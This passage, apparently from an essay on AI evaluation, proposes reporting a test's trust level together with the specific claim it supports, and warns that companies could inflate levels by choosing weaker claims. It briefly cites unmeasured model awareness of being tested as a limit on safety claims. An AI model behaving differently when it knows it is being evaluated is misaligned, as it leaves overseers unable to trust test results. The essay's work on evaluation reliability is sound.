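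A gated level that requires a stated claim must still include that claim in the grade. The executive would need something like "level 6 for ranking these two models, level 2 for showing that failures are rarer than one in a million, because of too few runs and unmeasured awareness". This is short enough for a meeting, and anyone who doubts it can ask for the profile and the argument behind it. But a company could abuse this system, because it can raise almost any test's level by choosing a weaker claim. Before relying on the level 6, the executive has to check that the release doesn't depend on a stronger claim.
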